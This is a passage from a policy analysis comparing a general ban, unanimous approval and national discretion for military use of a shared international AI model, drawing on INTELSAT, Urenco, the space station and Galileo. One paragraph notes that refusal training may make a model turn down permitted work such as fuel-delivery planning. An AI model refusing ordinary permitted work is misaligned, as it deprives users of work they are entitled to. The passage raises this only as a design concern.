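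CFG's blueprint has no rule on military use. It would assign cybersecurity research that could be used for attacks to in-house teams in secure facilities, which restricts who sees the research but doesn't settle what members may do with it. It would also license the weights of riskier models to "qualified firms" in exchange for funding, but it does not specify whether an arms manufacturer could qualify. The lack of a rule should not be read as limiting the institution to civilian work, because one of the blueprint's two basic requirements is that the institution improve Europe's security from the first day.

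### INTELSAT banned the wrong category

Governments have tried narrower bans before. Article III of the 1971 agreement on INTELSAT, the satellite organisation, banned military use only of "specialized" services. Article I defined these as services outside ordinary public telecommunications, such as radio navigation, weather observation and surveys of the Earth's resources.

Public telecommunications included telephone calls, data transmission and leased circuits, which were what armed forces mostly wanted from a communications satellite. A defence ministry could lease a circuit on the same terms as a bank without anyone breaking or reinterpreting the agreement. The members privatised the network in 2001, and the company that took over the satellites later set up a subsidiary to sell capacity to the American armed forces and other government customers.

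The text never barred armies from the public service, so it would be unfair to call this a failed ban. INTELSAT's members also included rivals such as India and Pakistan, so rivals can share a system without a general ban on military use when it gives both the same modest benefit. A frontier model might give a much larger benefit to whichever army used it better.

Negotiators could easily repeat this mistake with AI by agreeing that the laboratory will never train a "specialised military model" and then announcing a civilian project. A general-purpose model is the equivalent of INTELSAT's public service. An army could open an ordinary account and use the model to sort aerial photographs, and the ban would not apply.

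### The EU's civil-only research money

Article 7 of the 2021 regulation on Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires the research it funds to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". The previous programme, which began in 2014, had the same rule. The EU pays for defence research through a separate, much smaller fund. A general ban might push an AI laboratory's members to do likewise and set up a separate military programme alongside the civilian one.

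The rule limits the aim of a project rather than the later use of its results. A university may take the money to build a radar that finds avalanche victims under snow. If a company later adapts the radar to find soldiers behind walls, nobody has broken the rule, because the funded project aimed only to find avalanche victims. Applied to a shared model, the same wording would stop the laboratory from setting out to build a weapon but would let every member's army use the finished model.

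Even this fairly mild rule has come under pressure since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In a January 2024 white paper, the European Commission asked whether to keep it, drop it from parts of the next programme or create a separate fund for dual-use research. In 2025 the Commission proposed opening the next programme, due to start in 2028, to dual-use projects. At the end of that year the EU amended the current programme's regulation to let some start-up support go to companies with dual-use or defence products, but kept the general rule for the rest of the programme.

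The EU relaxed its rule more openly than ESA, whose members came to read "peaceful" differently without changing their convention. The EU's phrase "exclusive focus on civil applications" leaves little room for reinterpretation, so the Commission had to publish a proposal, and the Parliament and governments had to vote on it. A government that joins a laboratory because of its civilian rule therefore has good reason to insist on plain wording. The wording may still change eventually, but the government will be able to see when someone tries to change it.

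### How companies' bans have fared

AI companies have written bans of both kinds into their policies. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade "military and warfare" uses in general and weapons development in particular. The company then removed the general ban but kept the one on developing or using weapons. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, an American defence research agency. By the end of 2024 it had agreed to work with Anduril, a maker of military drones, on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a US defence department contract worth up to $200 million.

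In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare. It dropped the list in February 2025. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

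Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses, which Abecassis and colleagues cite as a reason other countries cannot rely on the models. In November 2024 Meta kept the ban but exempted American national security agencies and their contractors. It later extended the exemption to some allies.

None of these companies needed anyone's consent to change its policy, so the changes are weak evidence about how long a treaty ban would last. But they do show how quickly a developer can drop its own promise once it wants defence customers.

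Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US defence department, now also called the Department of War, and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). It barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department demanded a right to "all lawful use" without those limits, and Anthropic refused. President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by announcing on 27 February 2026 that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

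Hegseth followed this on 3 March with a formal finding that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work. It relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court:

- In California, a district court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in question covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court found that enforcing contractual limits in good faith was neither. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court's permanent injunction against that designation remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).
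- In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was a form of manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

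ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges in the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but saw the question as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with the version of Claude it had already delivered, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

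By 13 November, Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling too. It had kept the two limits the defence department objected to, but in practice had lost the department as a customer. Unless the challenge succeeds, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, although the ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government.

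### Would a treaty body be safer than a company?

A treaty body would have a large advantage over Anthropic, because the governments would have agreed to the limits themselves. The Pentagon could demand "all lawful use" because no law forbade, at least in the same terms, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out. If a treaty forbids a use, a member that goes ahead with it breaks international law, but it may not break its own law. In Britain, for example, a treaty changes domestic law only when Parliament passes an act. The treaty should therefore require every member to write the ban into national law.

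A company is also subject to the government of the country where it works. Belfield notes that the main American law for directing industry, the Defense Production Act, centres on making companies fill government orders before any others. A host country might have similar powers over an AI laboratory's data centres. International organisations usually have an agreement in which the host promises not to search their premises or seize their property. The laboratory would need an agreement that also protects it from orders to provide computing time or change the model.

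EFAI, as its founders have planned it, would lack much of this protection. Its laboratory will be a European company with a registered office in one country, and its shareholders can normally change its statutes. If only those statutes banned military use, EFAI's legal position would be closer to Anthropic's than to CERN's.

CFG's Joint Undertaking has a different weakness, which is that the EU's member governments adopt such a body's founding regulation by qualified majority and could remove a ban from it the same way. A single neutral country could not stop them, and neither could Britain, Switzerland or Canada, CFG's proposed partners outside the EU, because they have no vote on EU regulations. These partners could join a civilian laboratory that other governments later turn into a military one. A separate treaty that needs every member's consent to amend would protect these countries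 better, though CFG rejected that route as too slow.

The laboratory could enforce its ban by training the model to refuse forbidden requests, as Anthropic did. If a defence ministry distrusts such a model and avoids it, that serves the purpose of a general ban. A ban on named uses is harder to enforce this way, because the ministry will worry that the training has also made the model refuse some permitted work, such as planning fuel deliveries. In the Washington ruling, the appeals court cited cases in which Claude had supposedly refused the government's requests, even though Anthropic later resolved them. For permitted military users, the laboratory might do better to rely on account rules and records, although it would then lose a technical barrier.

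### The six test cases under each ban

The table shows how the two sample sentences apply to the cases from the previous section. For the general ban, it defines military use by its purpose and intelligence use by its user, as recommended there.

| Use of the model | General ban | Ban on named uses |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry runs its payroll and translates documents | Allowed, unless a document serves an operation | Allowed, unless a translation helps to select a target |
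| A military hospital decides which patients to treat first | Open to dispute without a medical exemption | Allowed |
| A signals-intelligence agency defends a civilian power grid | Forbidden without an exception | Allowed if the networks' owners agree |
| An intelligence agency analyses intercepted messages | Forbidden | Forbidden if it collected them in bulk, otherwise allowed |
| An army selects targets in a war of self-defence | Forbidden | Forbidden |
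| Engineers design a weapon | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The bans all prohibit using the model for weapons and targeting, the uses most people have in mind when they argue about military AI. They differ mainly on intelligence agencies and the support work that keeps an army running. A government could therefore accept a ban on named uses, tell its voters that the model will never choose whom to kill, and still let its spies use it to read a foreign minister's messages. If the minister served in another member's government, only the separate rule against spying on fellow members would prohibit this.

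The general ban looks too strict in two cases, so it should include the exceptions suggested earlier for medical care and for agencies that defend civilian networks. With those exceptions, the ban forbids most of the uses a neutral country would object to and few that the country would want to keep.

Self-defence is the case most likely to break either ban. Suppose a member is invaded and its army asks for help finding the enemy's artillery. Under hosted access, the laboratory's staff would have to refuse a country that helped pay for the model. With a national copy, the army would probably use the model without asking. The council could not help either. The members could accept that outcome or write an exception for a member under armed attack. The exception would need to specify who decides that an attack has happened, since governments that start wars usually claim to be defending themselves.

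## Requiring unanimous approval for each military use

If each military use required unanimous approval, an invaded member would have to ask the council for permission to use the shared model against the invader, and any other member could veto the request. The members would decide case by case whether a war is defensive, whereas under a ban they would have to settle that question in advance. How much military use the rule allows in practice depends on the procedure and on who the members are.

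### From application to approval

A member government should submit the application, even when the user would be an air force or an arms manufacturer, because the other members can hold a government to its commitments. A government should also submit any request for the laboratory to train a version of the model for an army. Users from outside the membership need a separate rule, such as the consensus that the space station's partners require, which the next section covers.

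The other members need enough information to decide, and armed forces will want to give them as little as possible. It is reasonable to require an application to state at least which body will use the model, for what task, through which form of access, with what kind of data and for how long, and who will check the answers before anyone acts on them. The application can leave out places, dates, targets and sources. For example, an army's supply command might apply to use the model for two years to plan deliveries of food, fuel and spare parts, with an officer signing off each plan. The other governments would learn that the army uses the model for logistics, but not where its brigades are.

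An approval can cover one operation, a class of uses or a whole programme. Voting on single operations gives the other members the most control, but a brigade that needs a vote for every convoy will soon use a different model. A class approval covers everything that fits a description, so the council votes only once. But the uses made under a class approval tend to expand. A command with permission to plan deliveries may start to include ammunition, and later ask the model which unit should attack first so that supplies last. The description should therefore list the uses it excludes.

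A programme approval covers a project from start to finish, such as an air-defence system whose engineers use the model for ten years. It is the hardest kind of approval to reverse, because by the third year the applicant will have spent heavily and may have built a derived model.

The treaty also has to settle how abstentions count. The sample annex on the meaning of "peaceful" required every member to vote in favour, which suits a lasting change to the treaty's meaning. For a permission that soon expires, it is more reasonable to approve the use despite abstentions, so that an uneasy government can abstain without blocking the others. The treaty can treat silence the same way, as NATO often does when it circulates a draft decision that takes effect unless a member objects by a deadline.

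Withdrawal needs its own voting rule. If it required unanimity, the user could vote against it and keep the permission for ever. If one member could withdraw an approval at any time, no army would rely on the model for anything important. A fixed term with suspension by a large majority lies between the two:

> A member may put the shared model, its outputs or a derived model to military or intelligence use only if the member's government has applied in writing and the council has approved that class of uses. The application fails if any other member votes against it within 30 days and gives written reasons, or if more than a third of the members abstain or do not reply. An approval lasts two years, but two-thirds of the members other than the user may suspend it earlier.

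The laboratory can enforce a suspension only under hosted access. The council may want to give users time to wind down, since a field hospital shouldn't lose the model in the middle of a battle.

### How often ten governments would all agree

Suppose the council has ten members, each is 95% likely to agree to a proposal, and the votes are independent, so that one government's choice gives no clue to another's. The chance that all ten agree is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. If each member is only 80% likely to agree, the chance falls to about 11%. With that same 80% likelihood, a rule requiring only seven votes would succeed about 88% of the time, because it allows up to three refusals.

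The applicant will presumably vote for its own proposal, which raises the two figures for unanimity to 63% and 13%. The number of members matters more. If each member has a 95% chance of approving, seven members will all approve about 70% of the time, but 27 members, as many as the EU has, will all approve only about 25% of the time. Approvals would therefore get harder to obtain every year if a laboratory kept admitting countries, as Brundage wants.

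Real votes are not independent, because allies consult each other and some proposals are much easier to accept than others. The table shows how much this can change the result.

| Assumption about the ten members | All ten agree | At least seven agree |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 95% likely to agree, independently | 60% | Over 99% |
| Each is 80% likely to agree, independently | 11% | 88% |
| Each is 80% likely to agree, but they all vote the same way | 80% | 80% |
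| Half of the proposals are routine (each member 99% likely to agree) and half are contentious (61%) | 46% | 70% |
| One member always refuses and the other nine are 80% likely to agree, independently | 0% | 74% |

In the fourth row, each member still agrees to 80% of proposals on average, but proposals win unanimous approval about four times as often as in the second row. Nearly all the approved proposals are routine. A contentious one has less than a 1% chance of getting all ten votes. A unanimity rule may therefore work quite well for using the model in field hospitals but effectively ban its use for targeting.

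The most important case for a drafter is a government whose constitution or coalition agreement rules out helping foreign armies. In a ten-member project, the other nine governments can't approve such help without its vote, however much they support it. Before choosing unanimity, the negotiators should ask each government which classes of use it would never approve. If any government names a use, the treaty might as well ban it explicitly or drop the unanimity requirement for it.

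### Urenco and the uranium for tritium

Urenco, a company that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, shows how a unanimity rule works in practice. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands created the framework for the company in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, printed in the UK Government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). A Joint Committee with one representative from each government supervises the work and takes "all its decisions by unanimous vote". The treaty has no rule on abstention. The committee's decisions cover safeguards, secrecy, licences for outsiders and exports of equipment or materials from the three countries.

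The treaty's limits on use are narrower than a general promise of peaceful purposes. Under Article VI, the three governments must not let the technology or material help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and the joint companies must not make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The article does not forbid making fuel for a submarine.

The dispute concerned tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes American nuclear warheads more powerful. It decays by about 5.5% a year, so the United States has to keep replacing it. The government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) makes it in Watts Bar 1, a reactor that also produces electricity for the public. Urenco, which has an enrichment plant in New Mexico, wanted to sell uranium to TVA. Under the Washington Agreement between the United States and the three Urenco governments, uranium from that plant may be used only for "peaceful,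 non-explosive purposes".

*Interagency Review Needed to Update U.S. Position on Enriched Uranium* (2014), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes two readings of that phrase. The narrow reading relies on a more specific rule in the same agreement, which bars using the uranium to make further "special nuclear material" for weapons. The agreement defines that term to include plutonium but not tritium, which suggests that the uranium can be used to make tritium. On the broad reading, the specific rule only adds emphasis, and the uranium cannot be used for any military purpose.

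Urenco's managers put the narrow reading to the Joint Committee in July 2005. According to the company, the committee confirmed that the uranium was for peaceful purposes but placed no restrictions on the sale to TVA and did not distinguish between reactors that made tritium and those that didn't. Urenco's American subsidiary signed contracts with TVA in 2006 and 2010.

The US Department of Energy still refused to let TVA use Urenco's uranium for tritium. American officials told GAO that other countries might follow the example and use uranium the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes to make tritium for weapons. The military user therefore enforced the limit itself, although the committee whose members each had a veto had apparently allowed the sale.

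When German opposition politicians asked about this in 2017, the federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *URENCO-Uran für Dual-Use-Atomreaktoren der USA zur Herstellung von Tritium für Atomwaffen* (2017) that the committee's discussions were strictly confidential and that it could disclose them only with British and Dutch consent. It denied having decided to allow supplies for tritium and said that, as far as it knew, TVA used none of Urenco's material that way. The Dutch government later gave a similar assurance in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal* (2018), which says that American authorities had looked into the reports and found them incorrect, and that the US nuclear regulator had confirmed that Watts Bar used no Urenco material.

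So there is no good evidence that Urenco's uranium was ever used to make tritium. But the case shows how a veto can fail when sales are allowed by default. The German government said that the committee discussed the American plant's customers but did not approve individual sales in the US market. If a sale can go ahead without a vote, a government that objects has to propose a restriction, which itself needs unanimous approval. Either of the other two governments could then veto the restriction, and the sale would go ahead. An AI treaty should state explicitly that each military use is prohibited unless all the parties approve it.

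### Britain's request to Urenco

On 29 June 2026, Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help rebuild a supply of reactor fuel "for defence purposes", meaning mainly for nuclear submarines. Mareike Hermeier, a Left party member of the German parliament, argued that the Treaty of Almelo's unanimity principle gives Germany a veto, as taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco* reported.

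*United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts, gives good reasons to doubt this. The Treaty of Almelo bars its parties from using the centrifuges commercially outside the partnership, but a plant that serves only the Royal Navy would not be commercial. The Joint Committee can refuse to supply outsiders, but the treaty gives it no explicit power to refuse a partner. Article VI restricts only the joint companies and states without nuclear weapons, so it would not cover a separate British government plant.

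The partners have another way to block the plan. Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of the firm that makes the centrifuges, so a partner could instruct its representatives there to vote against supplying them. The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that this would be an internal company matter, perhaps hidden from the public. It would also be awkward for Germany because two energy companies, RWE and E.ON, own the German third of Urenco. German media reported in November 2026 that the government wanted to buy that third, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bund will nach Medienberichten bei Atomfirma Urenco einsteigen* (2026). Handelsblatt's sources said Britain had requested the purchase, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*, so its purpose was apparently not to obstruct Britain.

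The Dutch government has accepted the plan. In a letter to parliament, *Opwerking van radioactief materiaal*, Foreign Minister Berendsen (2026) wrote that when the partners founded Urenco, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for national defence, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. The International Panel on Fissile Materials could not tell whether anyone had documented that reservation at the time. Germany's environment ministry also told parliament in July that the plan was compatible with the Treaty of Almelo, Dagens PS reported.

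The Treaty of Almelo requires unanimity for decisions it assigns to its committee, but this does not clearly cover a partner's own military programme. The approval rule for a shared model therefore has to cover members' own military use explicitly, including their use of national copies and derived models. Any reservation should be written into the treaty itself, so that parliaments know about it from the start and don't first learn of it 56 years later, as happened with Almelo.

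### Abstaining without blocking

The EU has a more flexible version of unanimity for foreign and security policy. Under Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union, member governments normally decide unanimously, but an abstention doesn't block a decision. A government can also abstain with a formal declaration, which is known as constructive abstention. It then doesn't have to apply the decision, but it accepts that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

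Cyprus abstained in 2008 when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, whose independence Cyprus does not recognise. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Austria, Ireland and Malta abstained when the EU agreed to pay for weapons for Ukraine, and contributed to non-lethal supplies instead. Abstaining allowed these three countries to maintain their military neutrality without blocking the other members.

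Whether abstentions block approval could make a large difference to an AI laboratory. Suppose each of ten members is 80% likely to support a proposal, 15% likely to abstain and 5% likely to vote against. If abstentions block approval, the proposal passes about 11% of the time. If they don't, it passes about 60% of the time, or slightly less under the sample clause, which also limits the number of abstentions.

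Abstaining would protect a government less in the laboratory than in the EU, because the abstaining government has already helped to pay for the model's training. The treaty could at least make the military user pay for the extra computing and security, and let staff from an abstaining country refuse the work. The host country needs more protection, because abstaining would not stop an enemy from attacking the data centre on its soil. It should keep a full veto over military use of that data centre even if the treaty later moves to majority voting.

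### Secrecy, war and bargaining

Armed forces will object that applying for approval exposes the operation they are planning. Approving classes of use, such as logistics or translation, meets most of this objection because a class can be described without operational details. But an agency that applies for a narrow class, such as translating messages in one rare language, all but reveals which country it is monitoring. To avoid this, it would have to apply for a broader class, and the other members would then know less about what they were approving.

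The council could hear the details in closed session, but the German questions about Urenco show the problem with keeping everything secret. A reasonable compromise is to publish the approved class of use and each government's vote and reasons, so that voters know what their government agreed to, and to keep the rest of the application confidential.

A member under attack also can't wait for a 30-day vote. The members can approve some uses in advance, on condition that a member comes under armed attack, but that member shouldn't be able to decide alone that the condition has been met. Article 51 of the UN Charter already requires states to report measures taken in self-defence to the Security Council immediately. The approval could take effect with that report and lapse after 72 hours unless a majority of the other members confirmed that an attack had taken place. The members should also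 approve peacetime exercises in advance, since soldiers would make dangerous mistakes with a targeting system they had never used. A neutral government might refuse all of this, but its partners would find out in peacetime, when they could still make other plans.

It is harder to prevent members from trading their approval for unrelated concessions. In May 2023, Hungary blocked €500 million of EU military aid for Ukraine while demanding that Ukraine remove the Hungarian bank OTP from its list of alleged sponsors of the war. A member of an AI laboratory could similarly block the model's use in air defence until it won a research centre or a smaller share of the budget. Members could bargain again whenever an approval expired, and by then the user would depend on the model.

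The usual remedy is to require governments to give reasons for a refusal. Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union allows majority votes on some decisions, though not those with military or defence implications, and a government can still stop such a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". A duty to give reasons is fairly weak on its own, because any competent ministry can write a respectable reason for a refusal that is really about money. It works better if the project's treaty limits the permitted grounds, for example to breaches of international law, danger to another member or a conflict with neutrality. The council should also vote on applications and on the budget at different meetings. These rules would make bargaining more embarrassing but would not stop a determined government from doing it.

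Some governments will object that approving a use makes them party to it. This objection has some legal basis. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act is itself responsible if it knew the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for it. A government that approved a request to use the model for targeting, and later learned of unlawful strikes, would have trouble claiming ignorance, at least if the request had described the danger.

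Some governments may want to be accountable for how their partners' armies use the model. Under unanimous approval, a member's parliament can ask the minister why he agreed to another army's use. This responsibility also gives ministers a reason to demand conditions, such as human review of every target. A government that wants neither the responsibility nor a quarrel with its partners can abstain, although it may still be criticized for not using its veto.

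### Classes the council could approve

The table applies the procedure to the six test cases, using the definitions recommended earlier.

| Use of the model | Could the council approve it as a class? | Conditions or likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A defence ministry runs its payroll and translates documents | Payroll needs no approval; yes for translation | The class should leave out documents used to choose targets |
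| A military hospital decides which patients to treat first | Yes | Only medical urgency counts, including for enemy wounded |
| A signals-intelligence agency defends a civilian power grid | Yes | The networks' owners agree, and the agency reports every flaw it finds |
| An intelligence agency analyses intercepted messages | Only a narrow class | It names the subject, such as terrorism, and excludes spying on fellow members |
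| An army selects targets in a war of self-defence | Only in advance and on conditions | One neutral member could block it |
| Engineers design a weapon | No, the council should approve each programme | An interceptor and a cruise missile raise different objections |

Reading intercepted messages is probably the hardest use to approve honestly. Even if the approved class is limited to terrorism, governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and the other members can't see which messages the agency reads. A cautious council might approve the class for six months and ask each member's own intelligence watchdog to confirm that the agency stayed within it.

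Weapon design is too broad to work as a class. A neutral country might accept a system that shoots down incoming missiles but reject a missile that can reach a foreign capital, even though both need the same work on guidance and engines. The application should therefore name the weapon. The council should also decide at the start whether the engineers may keep a derived model when the approval ends, since they will be reluctant to give it up later.

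The members could write approval for document translation, military hospitals and grid defence into an annex when they sign the treaty. These uses would then not need a new vote every two years, and a government that objected to them would know before it joined that they were approved.

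## Leaving military use to each member state

Under national discretion, the member concerned would decide on each of these uses without a council vote. Governments have tried something close to this in two civilian projects, the International Space Station (ISS) and the Galileo navigation system.

### Who decides on the space station

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European governments that count as one partner signed the International Space Station's current rules in 1998. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reprints them. Article 1 of the rules describes a civil station "for peaceful purposes, in accordance with international law", but does not define "peaceful". Each partner owns the parts, or "elements", it supplies, such as Europe's Columbus laboratory.

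Under Article 9(3)(b), the partner that provides an element "shall determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes". The decision therefore belongs to the laboratory's owner, even when someone else wants to use it. If the American air force wants to put an experiment on Columbus, the Europeans decide whether that use is peaceful, whereas the US government decides for the American laboratory.

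A partner can't use this power to keep others from the station's common resources, such as electricity and crew time. Europe can bar an experiment from Columbus, but it can't deny that experiment electricity in the American laboratory.

Article 9(3)(a) is stricter about outsiders. A country that is not a partner, or a company under its jurisdiction, may use an element only if all the partners have been notified and have reached a consensus. An AI treaty needs an equivalent, because otherwise one member could share its access with an ally without the others' consent. But this rule would not stop a member from giving access to its own arms manufacturers.

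### How the Pentagon kept its access

*Military Use of the International Space Station*, Spradling's thesis from the late 1980s, follows the negotiations draft by draft. The US Air Force had sent Spradling to McGill University as a student. The US defence department concluded in 1983 that it did not need a station, and NASA repeatedly told Congress so. But NASA's head wrote in March 1984 that the station would be open to any paying customer, including the department, for peaceful purposes. In December 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced that the department wanted to do military research there. Spradling thinks the main motive was research for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme.

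This embarrassed the partners, who had presented the station to their voters as civilian. The Los Angeles Times' *Platform Will Be Used Peacefully, U.S. Promises Its Partners in Space* reported that in February 1987 the State Department assured them the station's use would be peaceful, while a source told reporters that the United States still wanted to keep its research options open on its own parts of the station. The American draft from that winter let partners keep American national-security work out of their own laboratories, but it also let the United States veto the partners' work there.

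None of the partners demanded a complete ban, and even Japan had indicated that small amounts of military research might be acceptable. ESA wanted the partners to judge each proposed use by consensus, in effect unanimously, but the Pentagon would not let up to 14 countries review its plans. The negotiators were therefore choosing between two of the three rules this reference compares, unanimous approval and national discretion, and they agreed to let each partner decide for itself.

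They also handled their disagreement over military use in letters outside the agreement. When the governments signed the first version in September 1988, the United States wrote to each partner that it could use its elements "for national security purposes" and would decide for itself whether a use was allowed. In its reply, ESA confirmed the American right to decide but avoided agreeing that such uses were peaceful. Ferrazzani and Farand stress in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement* that the letters also let the other partners refuse their laboratories to any experiment that didn't meet their own understanding of "peaceful purposes". The partners exchanged almost identical letters in 1998, when Russia joined and took the same position as the United States.

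Canada fared worst under this arrangement. All its hardware in orbit, including a robotic servicing system, counted as common infrastructure, so it had no laboratory from which it could exclude anyone. It settled for a promise to negotiate terms if it left, which Spradling took to mean that the United States would buy its hardware. Yet the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) had reported in April that Canada committed $1.2 billion after assurances that the station would have no military use. An AI treaty should state any national discretion in its main text, where parliaments will see it before they vote on funding.

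### What the armed forces did with it

Military use followed. *Highlights of DoD Research on the ISS* (McLeroy, 2012) dates the first American defence experiment inside the International Space Station to 2000. Another defence experiment, which exposed materials to space, went to Europe's Columbus module in 2008, and a naval research camera for coastal waters went to Japan's outdoor platform in 2009. *Space Systems Command SSC collaborates with NASA to launch Space Test Program* (SatNews, 2023) described plans for eight more defence experiments on the Japanese platform.

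ESA's Columbus laboratory has hosted two further sets of U.S. military experiments. The U.S. Space Force's *USSF launches experiments to International Space Station* lists one from April 2025, which included a Missile Defense Agency test of hardware and machine learning for delivering "near-real time actionable information". Space Systems Command's *DoW Space Test Program launches dual missions to ISS* (2026) describes the other, launched in May 2026, which included an army project that uses machine learning to calibrate antennas. Columbus had already carried a Pentagon experiment by 2019, when ESA's head said that the agency was not working on any military project.

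All of this is research, and some of it could be done at a university. In *Military use of the International Space Station*, Petras warned that the partners disagreed about "peaceful purposes" and that the agreement left unclear how far one partner could restrict another. That disagreement seems to have done little harm. Ferrazzani and Farand, both ESA officials, wrote in 2014 that the partners had made their decisions "without a trace of dispute".

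Leaving military use to each member state probably worked smoothly on the station partly because the Pentagon had its own satellites for anything more important. An army might want a frontier model for its main work, including planning and targeting, so the station's record is only modest evidence that the same discretion would work as smoothly in an AI laboratory.

### What could serve as a module?

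The station's rule works because each partner can refuse the use of the part it built without disabling the rest. If Europe refuses to host a military experiment in its Columbus laboratory, the United States can still run it in its own laboratory, and Europe can tell its voters that Columbus was not involved. Members of a shared model have no separate parts to refuse, because every answer depends on the same jointly funded weights. Under the station's rule, the weights would be common infrastructure, so all the members would be in Canada's position.

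A drafter could look for something else to treat as a module:

- **A national copy** is under one member's physical control, as Columbus is under Europe's. But it contains everything the other members paid for, and they could not keep their contribution out of its military use. It would give the user discretion without giving anyone else a right to refuse.
- **A share of computing time** works better under hosted access. The station's 1988 rules gave about 70% of the electricity and crew time to the United States, 13% each to Europe and Japan, and 3% to Canada. Ten equal members could divide 100 million chip-hours a year in the same way, which would keep about 1,140 chips running continuously for each. The laboratory could measure and cap military use this way. Station partners may also barter or sell their shares, so an AI treaty should let a neutral member sell its spare hours for civilian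 work only.
- **A nationally funded derived model** is closer to a module if the member builds it as an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original model. One country could pay for it, own it and remove it without changing anyone else's model. But to train it under hosted access, a defence ministry would have to send its data to the laboratory, and most of the finished system's ability would still come from the shared weights.

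A member's data centre is the closest match. If the laboratory runs on computers in several countries, each host could use the veto suggested earlier to refuse military work on its own machines. The laboratory could then send that work elsewhere, but the host would still have helped pay for the model's weights.

### Galileo's encrypted signal

Galileo offers another way to leave military use to each member state, without dividing the system into modules. Its Public Regulated Service is an encrypted signal for government users. The European Parliament names police, border guards and civil protection authorities as typical users, and the Commission expected many military users too.

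*Decision No 1104/2011/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) calls Galileo "a civilian system under civilian control". Under Article 3, however, each EU state decides, without a vote by the others, whether to use the encrypted service, who may use it and for what. The article adds that "such uses may include security-related uses".

The EU keeps a common set of security rules. A state that uses the service must appoint a national authority, which obtains decryption keys from a central security centre and distributes them to approved users. The authorities follow common minimum standards for keys, receivers and security incidents, and report on compliance every three years. The Commission can audit or inspect them. Companies need authorisation to make receivers, and non-EU countries need agreements with the EU for access.

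These standards protect the signal from leaks but do not restrict what it is used for. An army could comply fully while using it to guide missiles, and a civil protection agency could break the rules by being careless with its keys.

The 2011 decision is still in force, although the EU replaced much of its other satellite navigation law in 2021. The European Commission's *Request for a language waiver* (2026), a letter to Estonian officials, concerns a further decision on how states use the service in its first operational phase. The Commission bases that decision on Article 8(3), which covers technical requirements and guidelines under the common standards, so the decision should leave the choice of uses to the states.

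An AI laboratory could copy much of this for hosted access. Each government would appoint an authority to issue accounts to its ministries and agencies, and the laboratory would supply the access keys and set security standards. The laboratory could withdraw a key if an agency let outsiders use its account. But an agency that held a national copy of the model would no longer need keys.

The secrecy that Galileo gives its users is harder to reproduce with a hosted AI model. A Galileo satellite only broadcasts, so nobody at the control centre learns whether a receiver is in an ambulance or a missile. A hosted model has to receive and process each question, which may contain an intercepted message. Even if governments had full discretion over their uses, the laboratory's computers would still process their secret information.

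### What discretion offers

The main advantage is that governments with incompatible policies could join the same laboratory. France could let its army use the model while Ireland barred its own from doing so, and neither would have to persuade the other. A new member would not restrict the others' military use, though it might leave them less computing time, whereas a unanimity rule would give each new member a veto.

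The station partly supports this argument, because the Pentagon was very unlikely to accept ESA's consensus rule. But Austria, Sweden and Switzerland dropped out in 1988, between the final draft and the signing. Spradling reports that they cited cost, not military use. Sweden and Switzerland were partners in the 1998 agreement, so the rule evidently did not permanently deter every neutral country.

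An army would also not have to describe its plans to foreign governments, but the station gave partners less privacy than its rule suggests. Partners had to submit their plans for using it five years ahead, with enough detail on power, crew and computing for engineers to fit the experiments together. A plan within a partner's own share normally passed automatically, but the other partners still saw it. Spradling expected partners to do their most secret work elsewhere as a result. An AI laboratory that schedules large military jobs on shared computers would similarly reveal at least their size and timing.

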